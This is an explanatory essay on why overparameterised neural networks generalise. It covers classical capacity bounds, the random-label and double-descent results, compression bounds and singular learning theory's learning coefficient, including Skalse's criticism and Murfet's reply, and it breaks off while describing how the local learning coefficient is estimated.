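# Why overparameterised neural networks generalise and what structure they contain: singular learning theory, ARC's mechanistic theory and computational mechanics

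## Why is it surprising that large neural networks generalise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. A network generalises when it also does well on examples it was not trained on. Many modern networks generalise even though they have enough parameters to store their training examples outright. This is surprising because, according to textbook statistics, a model that large should memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. Researchers have argued for about a decade over why these networks generalise, and over what forms inside a network when training goes well.

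### Memorising and finding the rule

A network is trained to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The average loss over the training examples is the training loss, and the average over new examples from the same source is the test loss. Gradient descent lowers the training loss in small steps. Each step computes how the loss would change with each parameter, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the parameters, ∇L is the gradient (slope) of the loss and η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight and every gradient. Training is still hard to understand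 because so many simple updates interact in complex ways.

For classifiers and language models the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Cross-entropy cannot fall to zero if the source is random. On tosses of a fair coin, even a perfect forecaster has an average loss of one bit, and a forecaster who puts 90% on heads has an average loss of about 1.74 bits. The excess of 0.74 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the forecast from the true distribution. It is also the forecaster's generalisation error, which is how much worse a model predicts new data from the same source than the best achievable prediction. The generalisation gap is instead test loss minus training loss (or the same difference in error rates), though many papers call this the generalisation error.

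A small example shows the difficulty. The cubic y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ is overparameterised for the three data points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). It has four parameters, so it can fit the points in many ways, including by memorising them. The rule y = 2x fits, and so does y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 4, the rule gives 8, while the curve with c = 10 gives 68. Both have zero training loss, so the training loss does not distinguish them.

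A Bayesian would describe this with a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that weights each setting's prior probability by how well it accounts for the data. The three points rule out most cubics, but every remaining value of c fits them equally well, so only the prior can distinguish between 8 and 68. In a neural network, something must also distinguish between parameter settings that fit the training data equally well.

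### What classical theory predicted

Classical statistical learning theory looks for guarantees that hold whatever the source of the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory's central quantity is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The theory can bound this gap more tightly when the class of models has a lower capacity, meaning that the class as a whole is less able to fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. The main theorem is that training error is a reliable guide to error on new data, for every model in the class at once, if and only if the capacity is finite.

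A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, so people often measure capacity by counting parameters. In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as the class of functions grows. It first falls because the class can express more of the pattern, then rises because the class can also express the noise. Parameter count is only a rough proxy for capacity, since the curves y = sin αx have one parameter and infinite VC dimension, but more careful measures gave no more favourable predictions for networks. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that these measures, taken at face value, implied that no network with 100,000 parameters or more could do anything useful on new data. By the mid-2010s, however, networks with tens of millions of parameters were leading the field in image recognition.

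A natural defence was that training might reach only a small, low-capacity part of what a network could express.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this defence by randomising the labels of all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the architectures, the optimiser and its settings the same. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a procedure confined to simple functions should have failed to fit them. The table gives percentage accuracies for runs without explicit regularisation (techniques added to discourage overfitting).

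| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels with no retuning. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, by learning the signal that remained and memorising the rest. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as the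 share of random labels grew.

The same architecture under the same training procedure had a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones. Any bound on the gap that depends only on the class of functions, or on the procedure regardless of the labels, must hold in both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points. Regularisation helps, but it isn't what separates learning from memorising. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularisation did coincide with a failure to memorise in one case, when AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

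### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) then challenged the U-shaped curve. It measured test error as several kinds of model, including neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, were made larger. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, the error fell and then rose, as textbooks describe, until the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size, the error fell again and could drop below its earlier minimum.

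Linear regression shows why. Suppose there are n data points and d features, each a noisy copy of the quantity to predict. When d is about equal to n, there is only one exact fit, and it tends to need large weights of opposite sign, which cancel the noise on the training points but magnify it on other points. When d is much larger than n, there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads its weight over all the features, so their noise averages out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the whole curve with such features. The same reasoning implies that, with d fixed, adding data can make a model worse by bringing n closer to d, where the error peaks. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect.

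Double descent is a less firm finding than the random-label result, and its practical importance is doubtful. A well-known demonstration in deep networks, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces, used ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the effect is most prominent with added label noise and weaker when training stops early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) adds that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models.

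### The accounts on offer

Zhang and colleagues' experiment defeats guarantees that treat all the functions in a class alike. Another family of guarantees weights them. Before looking at the data, fix a code that assigns every function the network might compute a description in bits, shorter for some than for others. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

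where n is the number of training examples and K the length in bits of the trained network's description. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC for "probably approximately correct") extend this from a single function to a distribution over functions, which saves bits. The number of parameters appears nowhere in the formula.

Stored naively at 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception network takes up about 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the square root in the bound is then about 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 (with δ at 5%) would require compressing the network to about 1,400 bits. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes typically cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits, the information in the labels themselves, and at that length the square root is already above 1. So the bound can be used to distinguish learning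 from memorising, which was not possible with capacity. Refined versions do better than this arithmetic suggests. Wilson cites a guarantee from Lotfi and colleagues of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Compressed size works in such bounds, but other properties of the trained network have worked poorly. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a sequel to the LessWrong essay, describes Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 findings on bounds based on the size of the weights. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, those bounds grew with the amount of training data while the test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1. It did well on new points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, accuracy on these altered points was 0%.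 The network's decision boundary bulged around every training point and averaged out elsewhere. A guarantee that must hold for every model on every typical sample must also cover the altered sample, so it is empty.

Bounds can certify a trained network, but they don't explain why training finds a compressible one. Gradient descent itself may be the reason. In a linear model with more parameters than data, gradient descent from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Theorists call this an implicit bias because the loss doesn't include a preference for small weights. For the cubic above, it gives c ≈ −0.11 and a prediction of 7.32 at x = 4, much closer to the rule's 8 than to 68. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reviews conditions on the data under which the smallest-norm fit in linear regression predicts almost as well as possible.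 The evidence that the optimiser explains generalisation is weaker for deep networks. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent without random batches did nearly as well as SGD, and others in which drawing parameters at random until some setting had a low loss gave competitive results. The second method is impractical for large networks, but even small-scale success is hard to reconcile with the view that SGD's peculiarities are essential.

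If blind search finds good solutions, they must occupy a large part of parameter space. This is the idea behind flat minima, solutions whose parameters can change somewhat without raising the loss much. The standard measure of flatness uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues λᵢ give an effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where α is a small constant. This roughly counts the directions in which the loss rises steeply. A flat solution's parameters can be rounded coarsely with little increase in loss, so the solution compresses well. Wilson reports that larger networks had fewer steep directions after training than smaller ones.

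But networks that compute the same function can differ in this kind of flatness. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the curvature but leaves every prediction the same. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Murfet treats this rescaling as a dull example of a the more general fact that a network's parameters can always move in some directions without changing its behaviour. He says the number and arrangement of those directions differ from one solution to another. Second derivatives are zero along these directions, so they cannot show how wide the valley is. Singular learning theory therefore measures volume instead, through a quantity called the learning coefficient.

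Kernel limits simplify the network by making its layers infinitely wide. Under one choice of scaling, each weight then moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model over a fixed set of features, and theorists can solve its training exactly. Untrained networks of infinite width become Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian model of functions. Wilson reproduces the random-label findings with a Gaussian process, which fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even when some labels are altered and gradually loses accuracy on new images as more labels are altered. The fixed-feature limit leaves out feature learning, which Wilson considers largely what sets neural networks apart. Other infinite-width limits, known as mean-field limits, do let features change. In a later comment under *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, the LessWrong essayist cited these limits as the reason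 for having become slightly more hopeful about the field.

### Is there still a mystery?

Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, thinks the puzzle was exaggerated. He argues that good generalisation comes from combining a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that rises with its order. The polynomial fits simple data smoothly, bends to fit complicated data and can still fit pure noise. In the cubic example, penalising each successive coefficient ten times more heavily moves the prediction at x = 4 from 7.32 to 7.77. None of this is specific to neural networks, and the bounds that describe it are decades old.

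Wilson is right that these phenomena do not contradict statistics. A model that can memorise anything need not memorise when there is a pattern to find, and there are theoretical guarantees to support this. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple". Classical theory proves a link between the capacity of a class of functions and the generalisation gap, whereas the newer accounts call individual functions simple, which depends on the language used to describe them. In a code that gives the curve with c = 10 the shortest description, the same recipe picks 68. The compression bound holds under any code, but it is tight only if functions that are short in that code happen to fit the data. Wilson expects them to fit because Goldblum and colleagues found evidence that both trained networks and real-world data lean towards low complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues would call that a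 substantive assumption about the world rather than a theorem. They seem to have the stronger argument, but the two views are closer than they sound, since both rely on a match between networks and data that still needs explaining. Wilson also lists why larger networks compress better as an open question.

None of these accounts addresses what structure the trained solutions have, which is a separate question from why training yields solutions that generalise. A compression bound depends on the size of a file, which doesn't show whether an image classifier recognises an animal by its shape or by the texture of its fur. Conversely, a complete wiring diagram of one classifier would not explain why training found it rather than a memorising one with the same training loss.

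Questions about structure now mostly concern transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. A final step turns the vector into probabilities for the next token, and training scores these probabilities by cross-entropy. Researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a particular computation. To show that a set does this, they disable or overwrite its components and watch the output.

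Three research programmes try to go further than the accounts above. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, and the research organisation Timaeus applies it to neural networks. It uses the geometry of the loss to explain both why learning favours solutions that generalise and what structure those solutions contain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, looks for explanations of a trained network that would let us deduce its average behaviour without running it on samples. Computational mechanics is a theory of prediction from physics that the research group Simplex has applied to transformers. It starts from the process that generates the data and derives the geometry that a good predictor of that process should contain.

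## How does singular learning theory explain generalisation?

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a posterior over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. Watanabe showed that such a learner can predict well with very many parameters if most of them can change near a good solution with little effect on the predictions. The learning coefficient measures this freedom. It governs how much weight the posterior gives a solution and how well the learner then predicts.

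### Networks with a spare unit

A simple example is the network y = a·tanh(bx) plus random noise, which has one hidden unit with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a. If the data are pure noise, the correct function is zero. The network computes this function when either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. The correct settings therefore form a cross, the two axes of the (a, b) plane. Away from the centre of the cross, only one weight can move without changing the function. At the centre either weight can move, but moving both changes the function.

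Classical statistics excludes this case by assuming that the model is regular, meaning that different parameter settings always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This matrix measures, to second order, how fast the predictions change as the parameters change. Here its entries are averages of products of the slopes ∂y/∂a = tanh(bx) and ∂y/∂b = ax/cosh²(bx). Wherever a = 0, the slope ∂y/∂b is zero for every input, so the matrix has no inverse, and at the centre of the cross every entry is zero.

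A model with such points is singular, and most models with hidden parts are. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, traces singularity to hierarchical structure and hidden variables. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, lists mixture models and hidden Markov models alongside neural networks as singular models.

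Larger networks have the same kind of freedom. Suppose the data come from a network with three hidden units and the model has four. The spare unit can have outgoing weights of zero, in which case its incoming weights can take any value. Or it can have the same incoming weights as another unit, in which case only the sum of the two units' outgoing weights affects the output. If the data came from a network that needed all four units, neither option would exist. The amount of freedom depends on the data as well as the architecture.

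### The learning coefficient

Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at parameter setting w exceeds the lowest the model can reach, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings with K(w) < ε. Watanabe proved that, as ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. Leaving the logarithm aside, halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to pick out a parameter setting that is good enough. A low λ means that extra accuracy is cheap.

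The table shows how λ behaves for four simple losses. Each parameter is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the last two columns give the share of parameter space with a loss below the stated tolerance.

| Loss K | Half the parameter count | λ | m | Share below 10⁻⁴ | Share below 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| u⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| (u+v)² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
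| u²v² | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.1% |

The loss u² is a regular case, with one weight and one best value. The condition u² < ε confines u to an interval of length 2√ε, so the volume shrinks as ε^(1/2). With d such weights, the good settings fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume shrinks as ε^(d/2). The exponent λ is therefore half the parameter count in a regular model.

A loss of u⁴ arises when a network uses one weight twice, as in y = w²x, and the correct function is zero. There is still one parameter, but the loss is so flat near its minimum that λ is only 1/4. When a network has two copies of the same hidden unit, the loss looks like (u+v)². The data determine the sum of the two outgoing weights but not their difference, so the pair contributes as much to λ as one weight.

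The loss u²v² describes the single-unit network above when its weights are small, because K is then proportional to a²b². The settings with u²v² < ε lie close to both arms of the cross and form a wider region at the centre. Both arms have λ = 1/2, and the crossing adds the logarithm. As Carroll points out, counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards would give the centre an effective dimension of zero, because every second derivative vanishes there. That can't be right, since the loss is not flat. The volume law gives an effective dimension of 2λ = 1.

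Watanabe originally defined λ and m using the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior. Its largest pole is at z = −λ, and m is the order of that pole. For K = u², the integral is 1/(2z+1), which has a pole at −1/2. For K = u²v², it is 1/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at the same point.

For more complicated losses, we first find coordinates in which K becomes a product of powers, u₁^k₁ u₂^k₂ and so on, near each solution. If the change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor proportional to u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ and so on, then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ, and m counts how often that ratio occurs. A theorem of Hironaka's guarantees that such coordinates exist whenever K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Finding them is hard. Murfet told Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that each model used to take the work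 of about one PhD student.

Some of that work covers small networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound on the learning coefficient λ that equals the known exact value when the network has a single input. For a network with one input, one output and ten tanh units, where the correct function is zero, the formula gives λ = 11/7, or about 1.57, while half the parameter count is 10. With 100 units, λ roughly triples to 5, while half the parameter count rises tenfold to 100.

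### From volume to posterior weight

The weight that a Bayesian learner gives to a region W of parameter space, after seeing n examples, is proportional to

Z(W) = ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over W and Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. The free energy of the region is F = −log Z, so a lower free energy means more weight. (Logarithms here are natural ones, which makes the units nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

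For a regular model, approximating the loss by a quadratic around its minimum turns the integral for F into a Gaussian one. This gives nL + (d/2) log n plus a remainder that stays bounded. Statisticians use this formula as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for every parameter. The calculation fails for a singular model because it divides by the determinant of the Fisher information, which is zero.

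The volume law offers another way in. Parameters whose loss exceeds the region's best value L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, because the exponential makes them negligible. Those within about 1/n of L contribute nearly in full. The integral is therefore close to e^(−nL) times V(1/n), and taking minus its logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

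To leading order, a region's free energy is nL + λ log n. The first term measures how poorly the model fits the data, and the second penalises complexity, with λ in place of BIC's d/2. Since λ is never larger than d/2, a singular model's complexity penalty is at most BIC's and may be much smaller. The region's overall size under the prior affects only the bounded remainder, so with enough data the advantage of a low λ outweighs the disadvantage of a small region.

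This sketch omits the hardest part of the proof, which is to show that chance differences between the loss on the sample and the true expected loss don't invalidate the result. To show this, Watanabe assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, the loss is analytic, the parameters lie in a bounded region, and the prior is positive at the best parameters. The formula holds as n goes to infinity. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) also covers the case in which no parameter setting reproduces the source exactly, but the proof then also requires that the variance of the excess loss at any setting be at most a fixed multiple of its mean.

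### How fast the error falls

The free energy also determines how well the learner predicts. By the rules of probability, the loss of a Bayesian learner on example n + 1 is exactly the rise in its total free energy when that example arrives. Averaged over datasets, the rise is about L + λ[log(n+1) − log n], which is close to L + λ/n. Watanabe's result is that the expected Bayesian generalisation error, to leading order, is

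λ/n.

*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) gives the same leading coefficient for both expansions. In a regular model with d parameters and n examples, the error would be d/(2n). For the tanh network with 100 units and a correct function of zero, the error after 1,000 examples is about 0.005 nats, compared with about 0.1 for a regular model with the same 200 parameters.

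The small Inception network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had about 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images. If it were regular, λ would be half the parameter count, about 825,000, and the formula would give an error of 16.5 nats. That is absurd, since guessing all ten classes with equal probability gives an error of only 2.3 nats. For an error of 0.1 nats, λ would have to be about 5,000, or 0.6% of half the parameter count. Nobody has derived λ for a network of this kind, but the formula implies that a model with many parameters can still predict well if λ is small.

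The law describes an idealised predictor that averages the forecasts of every parameter setting, weighted by the posterior. No one can compute that average for a large network. The Gibbs error, which is the expected error of a single parameter setting drawn at random from the posterior, is closer to ordinary test error. It falls as (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the losses on individual examples vary across the posterior. Both laws need the assumptions behind the free energy formula and apply to new data from the same source as the training data. The theorems do not establish whether a network trained by gradient descent resembles a draw from the posterior.

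### Why learning can jump

The formula applies to one region at a time, so we can use it to compare different kinds of solution. If a simple region has an expected loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but a λ lower by 20, then after n examples its error term is 0.01n higher and its complexity term is 20 log n lower.

| n | Extra cost of errors | Saving on complexity | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
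| 1,000 | 10 | 138.2 | 10⁵⁶ to 1 for the simple region |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184.2 | 10³⁷ to 1 for the simple region |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197.0 | 1,100 to 1 for the simple region |
| 20,500 | 205 | 198.6 | 620 to 1 for the accurate region |
| 30,000 | 300 | 206.2 | 10⁴¹ to 1 for the accurate region |

The odds between the two regions are even near n = 19,800. Around that point, they shift from 100 to 1 in favour of one region to 100 to 1 in favour of the other within about 1,000 examples. Physicists call this a phase transition. Water, for example, freezes at the temperature where the free energy of ice drops below that of the liquid, and it changes from one state to the other with no state in between. Here the number of examples corresponds to the temperature. The posterior moves from one region to another, perhaps far away in parameter space, and its predictions change abruptly.

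The posterior also switches later than is best for prediction. By the λ/n law, the accurate region predicts better once 20/n falls below 0.01, which happens when n exceeds 2,000. But the posterior stays in the other region until n reaches 19,800, when the expected error drops by about 0.009 nats at once.

At large n, the posterior of a regular model narrows around one point, but in a singular model, as Murfet explained to Filan, it can pass through a series of increasingly complex and accurate solutions. It can also favour one of several equally accurate solutions. For example, the loss (w+1)²(w−1)⁴ is zero at w = −1, where λ is 1/2, and at w = 1, where λ is 1/4. The odds in favour of w = 1 grow only as n^(1/4), so doubling them takes sixteen times as much data. When the values of λ differ by 20, the odds in favour of the solution with the smaller λ grow as n²⁰.

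All these figures leave out the bounded remainder. If the prior gave the accurate region a thousand times less weight than the simple one, the switch would come about 770 examples later. Chance has a larger effect, typically moving the switch about 2,200 examples earlier or later if the accurate region contains the true distribution and the two regions' forecasts differ only slightly on each example. Murfet warned that unknown lower-order terms could in principle hide the effect, and that the constant term was not negligible in one small model he studied. The theory predicts jumps as the learner sees more data, but it doesn't prove that similar jumps occur over the steps of a training run. Murfet thinks it reasonable to look for them.

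### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse made the best-known objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalise. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of the functions that fit the data rather than others. In a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior over parameters and from the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. The theorems hold for almost any smooth map, including maps that favour functions that generalise poorly, so Skalse argues that they cannot explain why neural networks tend to learn functions that generalise well.

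Skalse illustrates this with a learner that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The only data point is (1, 1), which 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient and that the learner will favour it, although most people would call the constant function 1 the simplest. To get x⁴, the learner needs θ₁ = 1 and four products equal to zero, and a long product can be zero in many ways. The constant function 1 requires all of the last five parameters to be non-zero.

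The details need correcting. Whichever of the five functions is true, if the data cover a range of inputs, the loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. Each square contributes 1/2, whether the coefficient should be zero or one, so λ is 5/2 in all five cases. The many ways of making a product zero affect the multiplicity instead, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The learner therefore favours x⁴, but only through the much weaker log log n term.

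The argument works with a smaller example. In f(x) = bx⁴ + a³, the function x⁴ requires a = 0, where the loss grows only as a⁶, so λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The constant function 1 requires a = 1, where the loss is quadratic, so λ is 1. The simpler function has the higher λ, so ordering functions by λ can reverse their order by ordinary simplicity, as Skalse claimed.

Murfet did not dispute this when he replied under the post. He said that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure simplicity in the abstract. The same function can therefore have a low λ in one architecture and a high λ in another. He then separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, given that criteria such as BIC penalise every parameter. Murfet thinks that singular learning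 theory comes close to settling this, subject to doubts about infinite data and about gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on the data people give them in practice. He wrote that the theory in its current form provides no deep reason for that. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism, and added a link to Murfet's comment at the end of the post.

Other replies defended a link between λ and simplicity in neural networks. Carroll called the polynomial pathological and pointed to a small network in which the posterior preferred a solution with one active unit to one with two. Another commenter noted that the polynomial's symmetries are much the same everywhere, whereas a neural network has extra ones at simple functions. A network of units that output zero for negative inputs computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces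 line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, but it can't if the function bends there. The four-unit model of a three-unit source works the same way, and a third commenter argued from it that networks learn simple data more easily. Skalse conceded that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but argued that this is an extra fact about networks and that one must also assume that the world resembles a small network.

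Skalse is right that a theorem that also covers badly designed polynomials can't by itself explain the success of neural networks, and Murfet agreed with him on this central point. But Skalse goes too far when he writes that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map. The general theorems do hold for a wide range of maps, but λ depends on the map, the prior and the true distribution, so computing λ for a particular architecture is a way of studying its map.

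His complaint about infinite data is only partly fair. He says classical theory already guarantees good generalisation in that limit, since a learner with VC dimension d needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the best achievable error. But that guarantee uses the same d whatever the truth is, while the λ/n law gives a different and often much smaller constant when the truth is simple, as in the tanh network. However, its proof needs enough data for the loss on the sample to track the true loss across the whole parameter space. Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit 50,000 random labels, so 50,000 examples were not enough for that. Murfet regards it as an empirical question whether the limit is useful at realistic n, and reports that the free energy formula has worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model.

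Skalse also disputes the idea that crossings, such as the centre of the cross, must dominate the posterior. His counterexample is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on the same cross as x²y² but has sharp creases. Suppose both parameters range between −1 and 1, and a small square extends 0.1 from the centre in each direction. For min(|x|, |y|), the share of low-loss settings inside the square approaches 10% as the loss tolerance shrinks, which matches the square's share of the two arms. For x²y², the share is 18% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 55% at 10⁻⁸, and rises slowly towards 100%. So the objection holds for creased losses, and even for smooth ones the crossing dominates only at extremely small tolerances. It does not show that the theory fails for every network with creased units, because averaging over inputs smooths the loss. Kurumadani also notes that Aoyagi has derived learning coefficients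 for some of these networks.

Skalse's own explanation also leaves unexplained why networks give so many useful simple functions a high probability. He holds that a randomly chosen parameter setting computes a given function with a probability of roughly 2^(−C), where C is the length in bits of the shortest program for that function, and that training resembles random sampling among the settings that fit. A commenter replied that the mathematical argument for this probability gives only an upper limit on the probability of complex functions. The limit applies to any map that is itself simple to describe, including ordinary polynomials, which can generalise badly.

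### What the architecture and the data must supply

Murfet's reply to Skalse makes the remaining problem fairly precise. If the Gibbs error is a fair stand-in for test error, then test loss is about L + (λ + ν)/n, and explaining why networks generalise means explaining why L, λ and ν are small for real networks on real data. The architecture determines which functions are available and how many parameters can go unused at each of them, while the data determine which of those functions is correct. If most real-world functions made full use of every unit in a network, λ would be high and the same theorems would predict poor generalisation. Singular learning theory therefore needs an assumption about the world, as do the accounts based on simplicity.

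Theorists have exact values or bounds for λ in only a few kinds of network. Murfet lists networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, shallow networks with piecewise-linear units, and deep linear networks, which are products of matrices with nothing non-linear between them. Aoyagi found that λ stays bounded in deep linear networks however many layers they have, so the parameters in extra layers can add almost nothing to λ. Kurumadani writes that general formulas are largely unknown even for networks with one hidden layer, and that the paper's new upper bound on λ sometimes exceeds the true value when there are two or more inputs. These methods are far from being able to handle transformers.

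Exact values of λ might be misleading at finite n anyway. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that the theory is correct for large enough n but warns that its errors at finite n may be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. He adds that the exact result requires an exact singularity. For the loss u⁴ + 10⁻⁶u², for example, λ is strictly 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But it dominates only where the loss is below about 10⁻¹², so a learner with fewer than about a trillion examples would behave as if λ were 1/4. Trained networks probably contain many such near-singularities. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also treats the reliance on infinite data as a weakness and develops versions of the theory that hold at finite n. For a network of practical size, the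 relevant quantity is how the volume of good parameters shrinks at the precision the available data can resolve, which researchers have to estimate by sampling.

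## Can the learning coefficient be measured, and does it track generalisation?

Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient of a trained network by sampling. The estimates are fairly accurate in deep linear networks, where researchers know the true value. It is less clear whether the coefficient predicts how well a network trained by gradient descent does on new data. The evidence so far consists of correlations, and Watanabe's theorems do not cover gradient descent.

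### The coefficient of a single solution

Training produces one parameter setting, w*, while Watanabe's λ describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a version of λ for a single solution. It uses a small ball around w* in which no setting has a lower expected loss than w*. As ε decreases, the volume of settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w* shrinks according to the same law as before, with its own exponent λ(w*), called the local learning coefficient (LLC).

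Equally good solutions can have different LLCs. One example is the linear network y = W₂W₁x, where both matrices are 2×2 and the correct function is zero. If W₁ is invertible, all four entries of W₂ must be zero, and the LLC is 4/2 = 2. If both matrices are zero, the LLC is only 3/2, because there are nearby solutions in which both matrices have rank one, and those solutions have to satisfy only three conditions. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the best solutions, which is 3/2 here, while half the parameter count is 4.

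Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. Rescaling the weights around a unit therefore doesn't change the LLC, although it does change the curvature of the loss.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. The estimator perturbs the trained solution at random instead and records how far the loss rises. It draws settings w near w* from the distribution

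p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where Lₙ is the average loss on n examples. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these draws, multiplied by nβ:

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)).

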